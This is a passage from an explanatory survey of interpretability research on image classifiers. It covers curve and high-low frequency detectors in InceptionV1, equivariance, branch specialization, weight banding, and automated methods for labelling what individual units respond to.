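A made-up example shows why the two measures differ so much. Suppose that out of 1,000 image crops, 890 give an activation of 0, 100 give 50, and 10 give 500. The strong responses are only 1% of cases, but they contribute 10 × 500 = 5,000 to the total activation, as much as the 100 weak ones together. A later unit that sums its inputs receives half its total signal from those ten crops.

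In the same example, small labelling errors can distort the count. Suppose only the ten strong crops contain curves, but the labeller mistakenly sees a curve in 2% of the 890 inactive ones. He will report about 28 curves, and a perfect detector will seem to have missed 18 of them. The team did not publish a precision-recall curve, a standard measure of a detector's performance, because they expected such errors to dominate it.

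Expected value is a better guide than frequency to a unit's influence on the next layer, though it is still an approximation. Some later steps in the network keep only the highest value in a neighbourhood, which makes strong activations even more important. Images in the other two groups account for the remaining 45% of the expected value, which the team attributed to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. In support, they pointed out that attribution revealed faint curves in many images labelled as unrelated. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge because he began to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves.

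This argument is partly circular. The attribution drawings consist of the network's own features from layer 3a, which include earlier curve detectors, so the drawings tend to show curves wherever those detectors were active. The labels also come from one person and cover one unit. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues claimed only that any other cause of activation must be rare or weak.

### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

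To test the family claim, the team used tuning curves, which here plot a unit's response against the angle of the stimulus. They rotated photographs that strongly activated one unit. That unit's response peaked at its preferred angle, and as it fell, the response of the next unit in the family rose.

The ten units are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps and some smaller ones in the angles they cover. Even spacing would put them 36 degrees apart. Other units in the layer, which respond to curves at two different angles, partly fill these gaps, and Gorton later used a sparse autoencoder to find more curve features there. So the ten units alone only partly support the claim that the family covers "all angles."

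The count of ten curve detectors may reflect the method more than the network. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, describes the layer's activations using groups of directions, called blocks, instead of single directions. One 16-dimensional block responded to curves at every angle. As the researchers turned a drawn curve through 360 degrees, the block's contribution to the activations moved around a closed loop. They split this movement into components that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn, and the first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance. On this account, the layer represents angle as one continuous quantity, and each of the ten units responds to a section of it. This supports the idea that the units form a family but makes the individual units less fundamental. The result does not by itself establish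 that later layers use the angle as a single quantity, because it only describes the activations.

The team also drew curves by computer so that they could vary the angle and radius, which are not measured in photographs. The drawings that activated a unit most matched the angle and curvature in its visualization, and raised its activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The units responded to a wide range of radii, and changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, which is the most direct evidence for generality. Tighter curves activated a unit over a wider range of angles, as expected, because a tighter curve contains more directions, and a complete circle contains all of them.

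The units also responded partially to straight edges within a narrow range of angles. They might therefore respond to any shape with roughly the right direction, so the team tested them with drawings of two straight lines meeting at an angle. A unit responded when either line matched part of its curve, and most strongly when both did. The response grew as the team gradually rounded off the corner. The units therefore respond best to curves but also, more weakly, to shapes that share part of a curve's outline.

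In the drawings, barely visible changes in angle or radius could alter the activation by several standard deviations. The team saw the same fragility in other neuron families, as early as the network's second layer. If varying only two properties of a simple drawing has this effect, a photograph, with its thousands of pixel values, probably allows far more damaging changes. The general claim about curves is correct on average, but it does not allow a precise prediction of the activation for a particular image.

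### The weights between early and late curves

InceptionV1 begins with detectors for short edges and stripes. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the next layers combine these into rough line detectors, then into detectors for lines and early curves, and finally into the curve detectors of layer 3b. The step from early curves in 3a to full curves in 3b is the easiest to follow.

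Each early unit connects to each later one through a grid of five by five weights, one for each position. Let aₖ(p) be the activation of early unit k at position p, wₖ(p) the corresponding weight, and b a constant. Leaving out one intermediate step, the later unit computes

a = ReLU( b + Σₖ Σₚ wₖ(p) · aₖ(p) )

When the early and later units detect curves at the same angle, the positive weights in the grid follow the curve's tangent and form its shape, such as an arch for a unit that detects arches. The early unit detects a small stretch of curve, so the later unit receives a large input when there is a suitable stretch at each point along the arch. If the two units' angles differ slightly, the weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that the early unit fits better.

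When the early unit detects the opposite curve, in this case a bowl, the weights along the arch are negative. These weights can cancel what the team called echoes, the weak responses of early curve detectors in 3a to curves at the opposite angle. As a simplified example, suppose there are five positions along the curve, with weights of 2 from the early arch detector and −2 from the early bowl detector, and that b is 0. An arch that gives the early arch detector an activation of 1 at each position produces a total of 10. A bowl might give the early arch detector an activation of 0.2 at each position, adding 2 to the total, but it also gives the early bowl detector an activation of 1 at each position, which subtracts 10. The ReLU turns the resulting total of −8 into 0. Without the negative weights, the total would be 2 and the echo would remain. The real curve detectors in 3b have no echoes,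 as this reading of the weights would predict.

The pattern of weights also rotates with the detector's angle. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows this in four curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart. Early curves excite a detector at the same angle and inhibit one at the opposite angle. According to the article, these four were chosen for their clean weights and even spacing, so they are more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as a representative sample of the family.

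A further reason for caution is that the five-by-five grids come from multiplying two sets of weights, which ignores the ReLU the network applies between them. Each curve detector also has many smaller weights whose function Olah and colleagues did not understand. They saw no sign that these weights gave the detector a second cause of activation, but many small weights can together have a large effect.

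The connections out of the curve detectors are consistent with the same interpretation. Units in the next layer combine curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces. A circle detector, for example, combines curve detectors at all angles, and detectors for small circles in earlier layers use the same arrangement.

### A curve detector written by hand

If the large weights explain how the units work, someone who understands them should be able to build a curve detector without training one. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to do this with a network whose weights were set by hand. Olah made the first version, and Cammarata extended it. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the network has around 50,000 parameters, and their values were chosen without looking at the original network. It follows the same sequence as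 InceptionV1, from edges to lines to early curves to full curves.

When the researchers showed both networks drawn curves, the hand-written units responded approximately as the original ones did across a range of angles and radii. This is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of the weights, because a vague or mistaken explanation would probably not have produced a working detector. The method the team described is therefore enough to detect drawn curves and to reproduce how the response depends on angle and radius.

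The experiment does not show that InceptionV1 uses only this method, since different weights can produce similar responses. The copy was also less robust to colour and texture than the original. This is a substantial gap, because tolerating such differences is part of the generality claim and much of what makes curves hard to detect in photographs. Some of the small weights that the team could not explain may provide this robustness in the original. The experiment therefore supports the team's account of how the units detect shape more than it supports a complete account of the units.

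### The cost of ten units

The team expected to understand the curve family in a week, but it took months. That pace is a problem for a project that aims to explain the whole network, even though InceptionV1 is small by current standards. They responded that a few visualizations and dataset examples usually reveal a family's basic function, and that they had understood the essentials of the curve units at first glance.

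At a glance, unit 406 in the next layer, 4a, looks like another curve detector, this one for upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles. The dataset examples suggest that it actually detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The team preferred to describe it as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, but acknowledged that this was a matter of judgement.

Rotational symmetry offers a more practical way to reduce the work. The ten circuits are approximately rotated copies of one another, as are many of the circuits that feed into them, so a researcher who understands one has understood most of the others. Shah estimated in the Alignment Newsletter that this reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50. The copies are not exact, however, so a researcher who studies only one could miss an exception in another.

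## High-low frequency detectors and recurring structure in convolutional networks

High-low frequency detectors are a family of 15 units among the 256 in layer 3a of InceptionV1, one layer before the ten curve units. They respond to a fine, busy texture on one side of their field of view and a smooth or blurred surface on the other. Neuroscientists had found curve detectors in animal brains long before anyone looked for them in InceptionV1, but nobody had predicted high-low frequency detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article in the Circuits thread, explains how they work. It was partly a reply to the worry that studying single units might reveal only features that researchers had already thought of.

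"Frequency" here means spatial frequency, the number of times a pattern repeats over a given distance. Fur and printed text have a high spatial frequency, and an out-of-focus background has a low one.

The evidence about what the units detect resembles the evidence for curves. Feature visualizations always showed a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, even with a diversity term. The photographs that most strongly activated unit 3a:136 included a microphone's metal lattice and the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. The unit also responded to the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark, so it does not need the edge of an object. Each unit responded to computer-drawn patterns only within a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle. Cammarata hand-labelled a sample from the whole range of a curve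 unit's activations, but the article has no such sample for these units. The evidence against a second, weaker cause of activation therefore comes mainly from the visualizations.

### Two components on opposite sides

The weights show that InceptionV1 builds high-low frequency detectors mostly by placing units that respond to fine or coarse texture at any angle on opposite sides, rather than from earlier units that already respond to a change of texture at the right angle. The strongest weights into each detector come from two groups of units in the previous layer, one for fine textures and one for coarse, and all the detectors use the same two groups. Where one group excites a detector, the other inhibits it.

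To check that the groups were real, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a large table of numbers with a few simple patterns. Let w(k, p) be the weight from earlier unit k at position p to one of the detectors. The approximation is

w(k, p) ≈ h(k) · s(p) + l(k) · t(p)

Here h(k) and l(k) are unit k's shares in a high-frequency and a low-frequency component, and neither can be negative. The terms s(p) and t(p) are the effects of these components at position p. They can be positive or negative, and they are the only terms that differ between detectors.

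No single unit dominates either component, so each is a direction in the layer's activations. The five largest shares range from 0.93 to 0.55 in the high-frequency component and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the low-frequency one. When the researchers showed the network drawn patterns of a single frequency, one component responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and the pattern's angle made little difference.

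Suppose, for simplicity, that a detector has only two positions, left and right, with s = (1, −1) and t = (−1, 1). Fine texture on the left gives the high-frequency component an activation of 1 there, and a smooth surface on the right gives the low-frequency component an activation of 1 there, so the total is 1 + 1 = 2. If either fine texture or a smooth surface fills both sides, the total is 1 − 1 = 0. If the smooth surface is on the left and the fine texture is on the right, the total is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0.

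The factorization may look cleaner than it should because InceptionV1 passes the connections between these two layers through a small number of intermediate channels, a structure very similar to the one NMF fits. However, the researchers recovered similar components in other networks that lack such a bottleneck. One exception is an earlier unit that already responds to a contrast between textures. It could have contributed an oriented signal of its own, but its weights into unit 3a:70 resemble those of the other high-frequency detectors.

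### From texture to object boundaries

The next layer, 3b, uses these units mostly to detect object boundaries. The researchers ranked the units in 3b by the overall size of their weights from the high-low frequency detectors, and eight of the top 20 were boundary detectors of some kind. In a photograph with a shallow depth of field, the subject is sharp and the background is blurred, so a change in frequency is a good clue to where an object ends.

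Unit 3b:345, for example, detects vertical boundaries by combining high-low frequency detectors with detectors for edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. It has similar weights for detectors with the fine texture on the left and detectors with the fine texture on the right, so it responds to a change in either direction. Some units in 3b have negative weights for texture changes where their object should be continuous, because a change across the middle of an object is evidence that it is really two objects.

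### The census of early vision

In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted all 1,056 units in the first five layers into these families, using visualizations, dataset examples and the weights into and out of each unit.

Two simple types of detector make up 85% of the first layer, according to *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, Dynamically Typed's newsletter summary of the survey. Gabor filters detect an edge at one angle and position, using a grid of weights that form a few stripes fading towards the border. Colour contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other.

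Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite weights, and the second layer combines them. The edge-detecting grid in the first convolution example responded only when the right side was bright. The same grid with its signs reversed responds only when the left side is bright. A unit that adds the two outputs therefore detects the edge whichever side is bright. Such units, called complex Gabors, also tolerate small shifts in the edge's position.

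In the third layer, about a quarter of the units detect lines. Others respond to corners, very small curves, or fine and coarse textures, and one responds to a tiny circle.

Layer 3a contains the fifteen high-low frequency detectors and nine units that detect a boundary between coloured and black-and-white regions. It also has detectors for triangles, small circles and eyes. One unit detects the absence of colour, and almost all its large weights are negative. This unit computes roughly ReLU(b − c₁ − c₂ − …), where b is the bias and c₁, c₂ and so on are the activations of earlier colour units, so its output is positive only when all of those activations are low.

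Thirty of the 480 units in layer 3b respond to curves or shapes made from curves, such as spirals and circles. The layer also has boundary detectors, eye detectors, crude detectors for very small heads, and units that respond to fur parting in a particular direction. Many other units have no simple description. Some seem to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things.

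Olah and colleagues warned that the families were ad hoc. They suspected that some were real groups, but many were categories of convenience, and they had looked at many units for only a few minutes. A survey of units also misses features that don't align with individual units. Gorton later applied sparse autoencoders to the same five layers and found that at least some of the units nobody could interpret help represent interpretable features.

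### Equivariance

The high-low frequency detectors are nearly the same circuit at fifteen different angles. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues described many families with this property. A function f is equivariant to a transformation g if

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

For the curve units, x is an image, f(x) is the list of the ten activations, and g is a rotation. On the left side of the equation, g rotates the image, and on the right it moves each activation to the unit for the new angle. If instead f(g · x) = f(x), so that rotating the image doesn't change the activations, the function is invariant.

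The symmetry is visible in the weights. Suppose the weights from the high-frequency component to a detector for fine texture on the left form a three-by-three grid with rows (1, 0, −1), (2, 0, −2) and (1, 0, −1). Rotating this grid 90 degrees clockwise gives the rows (1, 2, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, −2, −1), which detect fine texture at the top. The low-frequency component has the same grids with the signs reversed. The real weights are less tidy, but they rotate in the same way.

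The pattern also occurs in reverse. Several colour contrast detectors at different angles feed a unit that responds to a green centre surrounded by purple, and this unit's response doesn't depend on the angle.

When the units in both layers come in transformed copies, the weight between two units depends on how they are related. Some colour units, for example, receive positive weights from earlier units for the same hue, negative weights from units for slightly different hues, and weights near zero from units for very different hues. Six evenly spaced hues would give 36 weights, but there are only four distances between two hues, so four numbers would describe all the weights. Olah and colleagues chose units with simple circuits as an example, and other units that respond to a range of hues have more complicated weights.

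Units that are rotated versions of each other are common in the early layers, while mirrored versions are more common in the middle layers. Mirrored pairs include units for dog snouts facing left and right, and units for a person to the left or right of an animal. Circle detectors come in many sizes, with the larger ones in later layers.

Families like these could be an artifact of how researchers sort the units, so Olah and colleagues tried a different kind of test. They trained a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1 in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. In layer 3b, the rotated half included curve, boundary and fur detectors much like those that form without this constraint. The design imposed the rotated copies, so the evidence is that training filled them with the same kinds of features. The match is qualitative,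 and the network's test accuracy was very poor because nobody had tuned it.

### Left-facing and right-facing dogs

ImageNet includes over a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units that respond to parts of dogs. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described a circuit spanning four layers that recognizes dog heads, with one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. At each step, units in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other. Both pathways then excite units that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

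The researchers called this "unioning over cases", and complex Gabors are a simpler example of it. If L and R are the activations of the two pathways, a rough version of the calculation is

ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L)

The result is 1 for a left-facing head (L = 1, R = 0) or a right-facing head (L = 0, R = 1), but 0 if both pathways have an activation of 1 at the same place. The circuit therefore behaves somewhat like an exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

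InceptionV1's weights depend on the position of eyes, fur and snout, whereas a much simpler network could have responded to any jumble of them. Units for a head with a neck, for example, detect the head only on the correct side. The final units also have weights that extend in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so that the snouts end up in the same place. However, parts of heads also connect more directly to the later head detectors, and *Zoom In* does not measure how much of the response comes from the two pathways. Its account is based on reading the weights, and it leaves testing that account by editing them to later work.

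### Branch specialization

Some networks divide a layer into branches, which are parallel paths that cannot exchange information until they rejoin. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, has two branches in its first two layers because its designers trained it on two graphics processors. They noticed that black-and-white Gabor filters formed in one branch and colour detectors in the other. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) found that related units also gather in one branch in many other networks.

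InceptionV1 has four branches in most of its layers, and the smallest is often the most specialized. In layer 3a, one branch has 32 of the 256 units but contains all nine of the detectors that compare black and white with colour. If the nine were scattered at random, the probability of this would be

(32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

In layer 3b, the corresponding branch has 96 of the 480 units and contains all 30 of the curve-related ones. The probability of this happening by chance is even lower, at less than 1 in 10²⁰. The researchers defined the families themselves and noticed the pattern before calculating these odds, but chance is still an unlikely explanation when the odds are this low.

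Another possible explanation is that larger grids of weights suit curves better, since the branches in question use five-by-five grids while their neighbours use smaller ones. Voss and colleagues replied that 3a and 3b are adjacent layers with fairly similar features, yet the five-by-five branch specializes in colour in one and curves in the other, which would not be expected from grid size alone. AlexNet's two branches also use grids of the same size, and the same division appears when researchers retrain it, split the early layers of other architectures, or train on photographs of places.

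Branches probably specialize because of feedback during training. The later part of a branch can only use what the earlier part supplies, so a branch that begins with a few colour detectors gains more from building further colour features than from starting on curves. But this does not explain why the same division recurs, and Voss and colleagues suspected that branches expose a structure that ordinary networks already have. They examined the weights between the first two layers of a version of InceptionV1 with no branches there. They applied singular value decomposition to the weights' absolute values to find the main patterns in how strongly units connect. The largest pattern separated colour units from black-and-white ones, and the next appeared to separate high frequencies from low.

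This suggested that a network with more than two branches would also divide by frequency. Voss and colleagues built one with four branches, which specialized in high-frequency black and white, medium-frequency mostly black and white, medium-frequency colour, and low-frequency colour. Because the weights suggested this result before the experiment, it is better evidence than another example found by browsing.

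The evidence is thinner in later layers. In those of AlexNet, Voss and colleagues saw dozens of small clusters but could not be confident that they weren't seeing patterns in noise. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) returned to the question for InceptionV1. That model's middle layers seem to contain a lot of superposition, so sorting their units by what they detect no longer works well.

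### Weight banding

Another pattern appears across the whole last convolutional layer of many ImageNet classifiers, where the grids of weights have horizontal stripes. The weights hardly change from left to right but change sharply from top to bottom. Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, tried to find the cause after one of them noticed the stripes by accident and at first took them for a bug.

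They hypothesize that the stripes compensate for global average pooling, which follows the last convolutional layer in most of these networks and replaces each channel's map of activations with its average. Pooling a seven-by-seven map reduces 49 numbers to one, so the classifier no longer receives information about whether something was at the top or the bottom of the image. A unit with striped weights can record that one feature lies above another before this information is lost. AlexNet, which doesn't use global average pooling, doesn't have striped weights.

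The researchers then changed one thing at a time in a simplified network that reliably developed stripes. When they rotated all the training images by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical. This ruled out a numerical fault and showed that the pattern comes from a difference between the vertical and horizontal directions in the photographs. When they removed the pooling step, the stripes did not form. But removing it also gave the final layer 49 times as many weights, and the network overfitted, so pooling was not the only thing that had changed.

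Another experiment complicates the explanation. The researchers averaged each row but kept the rows separate, so the classifier still received information about vertical position. The stripes disappeared from the last convolutional layer, as the hypothesis predicts, but to the researchers' surprise, clear stripes remained in the layer before it.

They repeated the two main experiments on InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG19, training each from scratch. Rotating the images turned the stripes in all three. Removing the pooling step at the end of the network eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 but not in VGG19, so pooling seems to be an important cause but cannot be the only one. The experiments did not measure how much a trained network's accuracy depends on the stripes.

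### The same detectors in other networks

*Zoom In* based its universality claim on anecdotal evidence about curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. It also called for stronger evidence that the same features, rather than merely correlated ones, form in many models and that the same weights connect them.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives some evidence that these detectors recur across networks. The researchers found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, and each network had a family that covered all angles. They also factorized the weights in AlexNet, a version of ResNet-50 and InceptionV3, and each time recovered a high-frequency and a low-frequency component with nearly opposite arrangements, which is evidence for a shared circuit as well as a shared feature. A version of AlexNet trained on places had some candidate units, though the article lists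 only three directions for it.

The detectors also appeared at similar depths, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. This agreement is less significant for AlexNet, which has only eight layers with weights, so moving one layer changes the depth by more than ten percentage points. All of these networks are convolutional, and the article does not report a systematic search that would show how often the detectors fail to appear.

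Entezari and Bair (2019) had reached a similar result while investigating what might make some neurons in the cortex of macaque monkeys selective for blur. They showed AlexNet simple shapes like those used in earlier animal experiments. Many units were selective for blur, and one prominent group responded to boundaries between sharp and blurred regions. Because they started with a different question and used different images, their finding makes it less likely that the family in AlexNet is a product of the Circuits team's methods.

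### Comparisons with animal vision

The most familiar similarities between artificial networks and brains are in the early stages. Complex Gabors, for example, resemble the complex cells in visual cortex. Voss and colleagues noted a looser parallel between branches and V2, an early visual area in primates, though they were unsure how useful the comparison was. One type of stripe in V2 contains cells selective for colour, while another is sensitive to orientation or brightness. In a comment published with their article, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes observed that branches in these networks specialize without branch-specific instructions, whereas many neuroscientists would expect cortical areas to need their own developmental mechanisms.

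These comparisons start from something already known in animals. *Zoom In* proposed a harder test, finding a feature in an artificial network first and then discovering it in a brain. Olah and colleagues thought such a discovery would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors to them as a candidate.

Some neurons in the mouse primary visual cortex may be a counterpart to high-low frequency detectors. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-part invariance in neurons' receptive fields, the regions of the visual field that affect their activity. A high-low frequency detector also has a two-part field, and each part responds to many different textures as long as they have the right frequency. A mouse neuron would be a close match only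 if its two parts preferred different spatial frequencies, which a two-part field alone does not guarantee.

Other researchers build a network to imitate a brain area and then study the network. Cowley, Stan and colleagues did this for V4, an intermediate visual area in macaques, in a 2026 *Nature* paper (abstract in Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*). They alternated between recording neurons' responses to images and training a model to predict those responses. They then compressed the resulting 60-million-parameter model into models 5,000 times smaller, with about 12,000 parameters and comparable accuracy.

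At that size, the researchers could examine how the models worked. Models of different neurons shared similar filters in their early stages, then combined the results differently. One model neuron detected dots, and the researchers used its workings to form a hypothesis about the circuit behind real dot-selective neurons in V4. A model can predict a neuron's responses without reproducing its connections, so confirming the hypothesis would require experiments on the neurons themselves.

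## Naming what a unit responds to

Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand to check one curve unit. Nobody could do this for every unit in a network, so researchers have developed automatic ways to name units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early method, which picks the best match from a fixed list of concepts. Later methods describe units in free text, and some use a language model to design experiments. A correct label doesn't show whether the network needs the unit, so researchers have also removed labelled units and measured the effect.

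### Measuring the overlap with a concept

Network Dissection needs images with labelled pixels. Bau and colleagues merged several existing collections into one dataset, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. A single pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

For each unit, a program runs all the images through the network and finds the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and keeps the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask, M. The program compares M with L, the pixels labelled with a given concept, and adds up the results over the dataset:

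IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Suppose mask M has 400 pixels, mask L has 600, and they share 200. The union has 400 + 600 − 200 = 800 pixels, so the IoU is 200/800 = 0.25. The unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

The activation threshold limits how high the score can go, so that cutoff is stricter than it looks. A unit's mask covers about 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept covers 2% of them, a unit whose whole mask lies inside the concept scores 0.5/2 = 0.25. If the concept covers 20%, the highest possible score is 0.025, which is too low for a label. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the number of labelled units but not the ranking of networks.

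In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied this procedure to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. They used a segmentation network to label the pixels and set the activation threshold at the top 1%. For unit 150 in the last convolutional layer, the best match was "airplane", with an IoU of 0.09. The training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane".

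The researchers then used unit 150 as an airplane detector on ImageNet, a different set of photographs. They classified an image as an airplane if the unit's highest activation was above 23.4. This rule was right 85.6% of the time, with airplanes and other objects weighted equally. So a unit with a low IoU can be quite good at detecting whether an object is present, even if it marks the object's outline poorly.

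The 512 units in that layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Some errors may come from the segmentation network, whose average IoU for objects was only 23.4%.

In the 2017 study, Bau and colleagues asked people to judge unit labels for an AlexNet trained on photographs of places. Raters saw 15 images per unit, with the strongly activating regions highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units had a description that people agreed on. For these units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few suitable words for simple patterns.

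*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared architectures by counting the distinct concepts that matched at least one unit in the last convolutional layer. ResNet came first, and InceptionV1 (there called GoogLeNet) came fourth out of five. Zimmermann and colleagues later ranked InceptionV1 first using an automated score, but that score measures how similar a unit's top images look, whereas the concept count favours layers with many units and depends on Broden's vocabulary.

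### What happens when the layer is rotated

Unit 150 could have a clear label simply because most directions in the layer's activations would have one. Bau and colleagues tested this possibility on the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer by applying a random rotation Q to the activations. With only two units, whose activations are a and b, a rotation of 45 degrees gives

(a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2

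If a responds to dogs and b to cars, each new direction depends on both.

The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the later layers of a network on rotated activations and reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% on the original ones. However, the number of distinct concepts that matched a direction fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced this number less. It also fell when they repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet.

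In these networks, individual units are therefore easier to interpret than random combinations of units, contrary to an earlier claim that the two are equally interpretable. But random combinations are a weak comparison, and the experiment does not show whether a method that searches for good combinations could find clearer ones than the units. The result also may not apply to the residual stream of a transformer.

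### Combining concepts

If a unit responds to something that Broden has no word for, Network Dissection gives it the nearest available label or none. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extends the list of labels by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The search starts with the ten best single concepts, combines each with others, keeps the ten best combinations, and repeats until the formula reaches a set length. One unit received the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

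For another unit, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts, including baseball fields and tennis courts but excluding football fields, raised the IoU to 0.17. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general. Across the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some increase is expected because a longer formula can fit the mask more closely.

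Mu and Andreas examined 128 of these units by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic. A formula can also be accurate without naming the feature. One unit was labeled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These all have vertical rails, a concept missing from Broden.

### Descriptions in free text

MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues (2022) presented in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, describes units without needing a list. For unit 150, it would take the 15 images that activate the unit most and mask all but the regions with the highest activations. A captioning network would then propose up to 50 descriptions of what these regions have in common. Hernandez and colleagues trained this network on descriptions of 20,000 units from seven vision models, with three people describing each unit.

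The most probable description is often too general, so MILAN chooses the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here E is the set of masked images, p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe them as d, p(d) is the probability of that description for any unit, and λ is a constant set to 0.2. Suppose "animals" has p(d | E) = 0.02 and p(d) = 0.01, while "grass near animals" has 0.015 and 0.0001. With natural logarithms, the scores are −2.99 and −2.36, so MILAN outputs the more specific description even though it is slightly less probable for these images.

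*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP instead of human descriptions. It takes any collection of images and any list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English, and uses CLIP to measure how well each word fits each image. It then records the unit's average activation on every image and looks for the word that best fits the images with high activations. For example, suppose three images activate unit 150 strongly, and CLIP gives "airplane" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 for them and "sky" probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Multiplying each word's probabilities gives 0.1 for "airplane" and 0.03 for "sky", so "airplane" is the better label even though "sky" fits the second image better. The full method weights every image instead of choosing a few, and it penalizes common words much as MILAN does.

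CLIP-Dissect can label all the units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. But it averages each unit's response over the image, which discards the information about position that Network Dissection uses. If airplanes nearly always appear against the sky, the averaged activations alone may not distinguish a unit that responds to airplanes from one that responds to sky.

An agent can test this by changing the images. In MAIA (Rott Shaham et al., 2024), a language model writes code to run experiments on a unit. The version in *AnyBottle* (2026) has functions for finding the images that activate the unit most, generating new images from text, editing existing ones and measuring the unit's response. In each of up to 25 rounds, the model runs a few small tests and revises its hypothesis. With unit 150, it could remove the airplane from a photograph of a runway, then generate an airplane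 in a living room. If the activation falls in the first case and is high in the second, the unit responds to the airplane and not to the runway. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation across photographs, if the editing program changes nothing else that matters.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor, SAIA, which can reuse results from its earlier experiments and summarize what a set of images has in common.

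Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MICLIP* that a high activation does not necessarily mean a concept is important to the network. In a final linear layer, a low activation with a large weight can contribute more to a class score than a high activation with a small one, and a negative activation can raise the score if its weight is negative. MICLIP therefore learns a linear map from a layer's activations to CLIP's embedding space, trained so that its output is close to CLIP's embeddings of both the image and the name of the class the network predicted. To label a unit, MICLIP passes only that unit's activation through the map and finds the nearest concept.

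### How good the descriptions are

Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's descriptions with human ones using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On four networks not used to train MILAN, it scored 0.31 to 0.38, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. Without the penalty for common descriptions, the captioning network scored 0.27 to 0.34. Some of MILAN's descriptions were clearly wrong, such as "noodle dishes" for a unit where people saw yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects. In a later comparison on the same kind of data, *DeViL* (2023) reported average scores of 0.362 for MILAN and 0.382 for its own method.

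Human descriptions are an imperfect standard, because people also see only the top images. Oikarinen and Weng instead tested the output units of a ResNet-50, which each stand for a known class. They used a sentence encoder to measure how similar each method's labels were to the class names. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.53, Network Dissection 0.30 and MILAN 0.28. The researchers also judged CLIP-Dissect's descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units, and on average rated 65.5% of them a good match.

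The output-unit test has become less informative. When choosing from the 1,000 class names, CLIP-Dissect correctly identifies 95.6% of the ResNet-50's output units, a simple method based on activation values identifies 99.4%, and MICLIP identifies all of them. MICLIP has an advantage because it learned to match activations to the predicted class names. When it chooses from 20,000 common words instead, its similarity score is 0.58, so it still often misses the exact name. These results don't show how well the methods describe hidden units, which have no official names.

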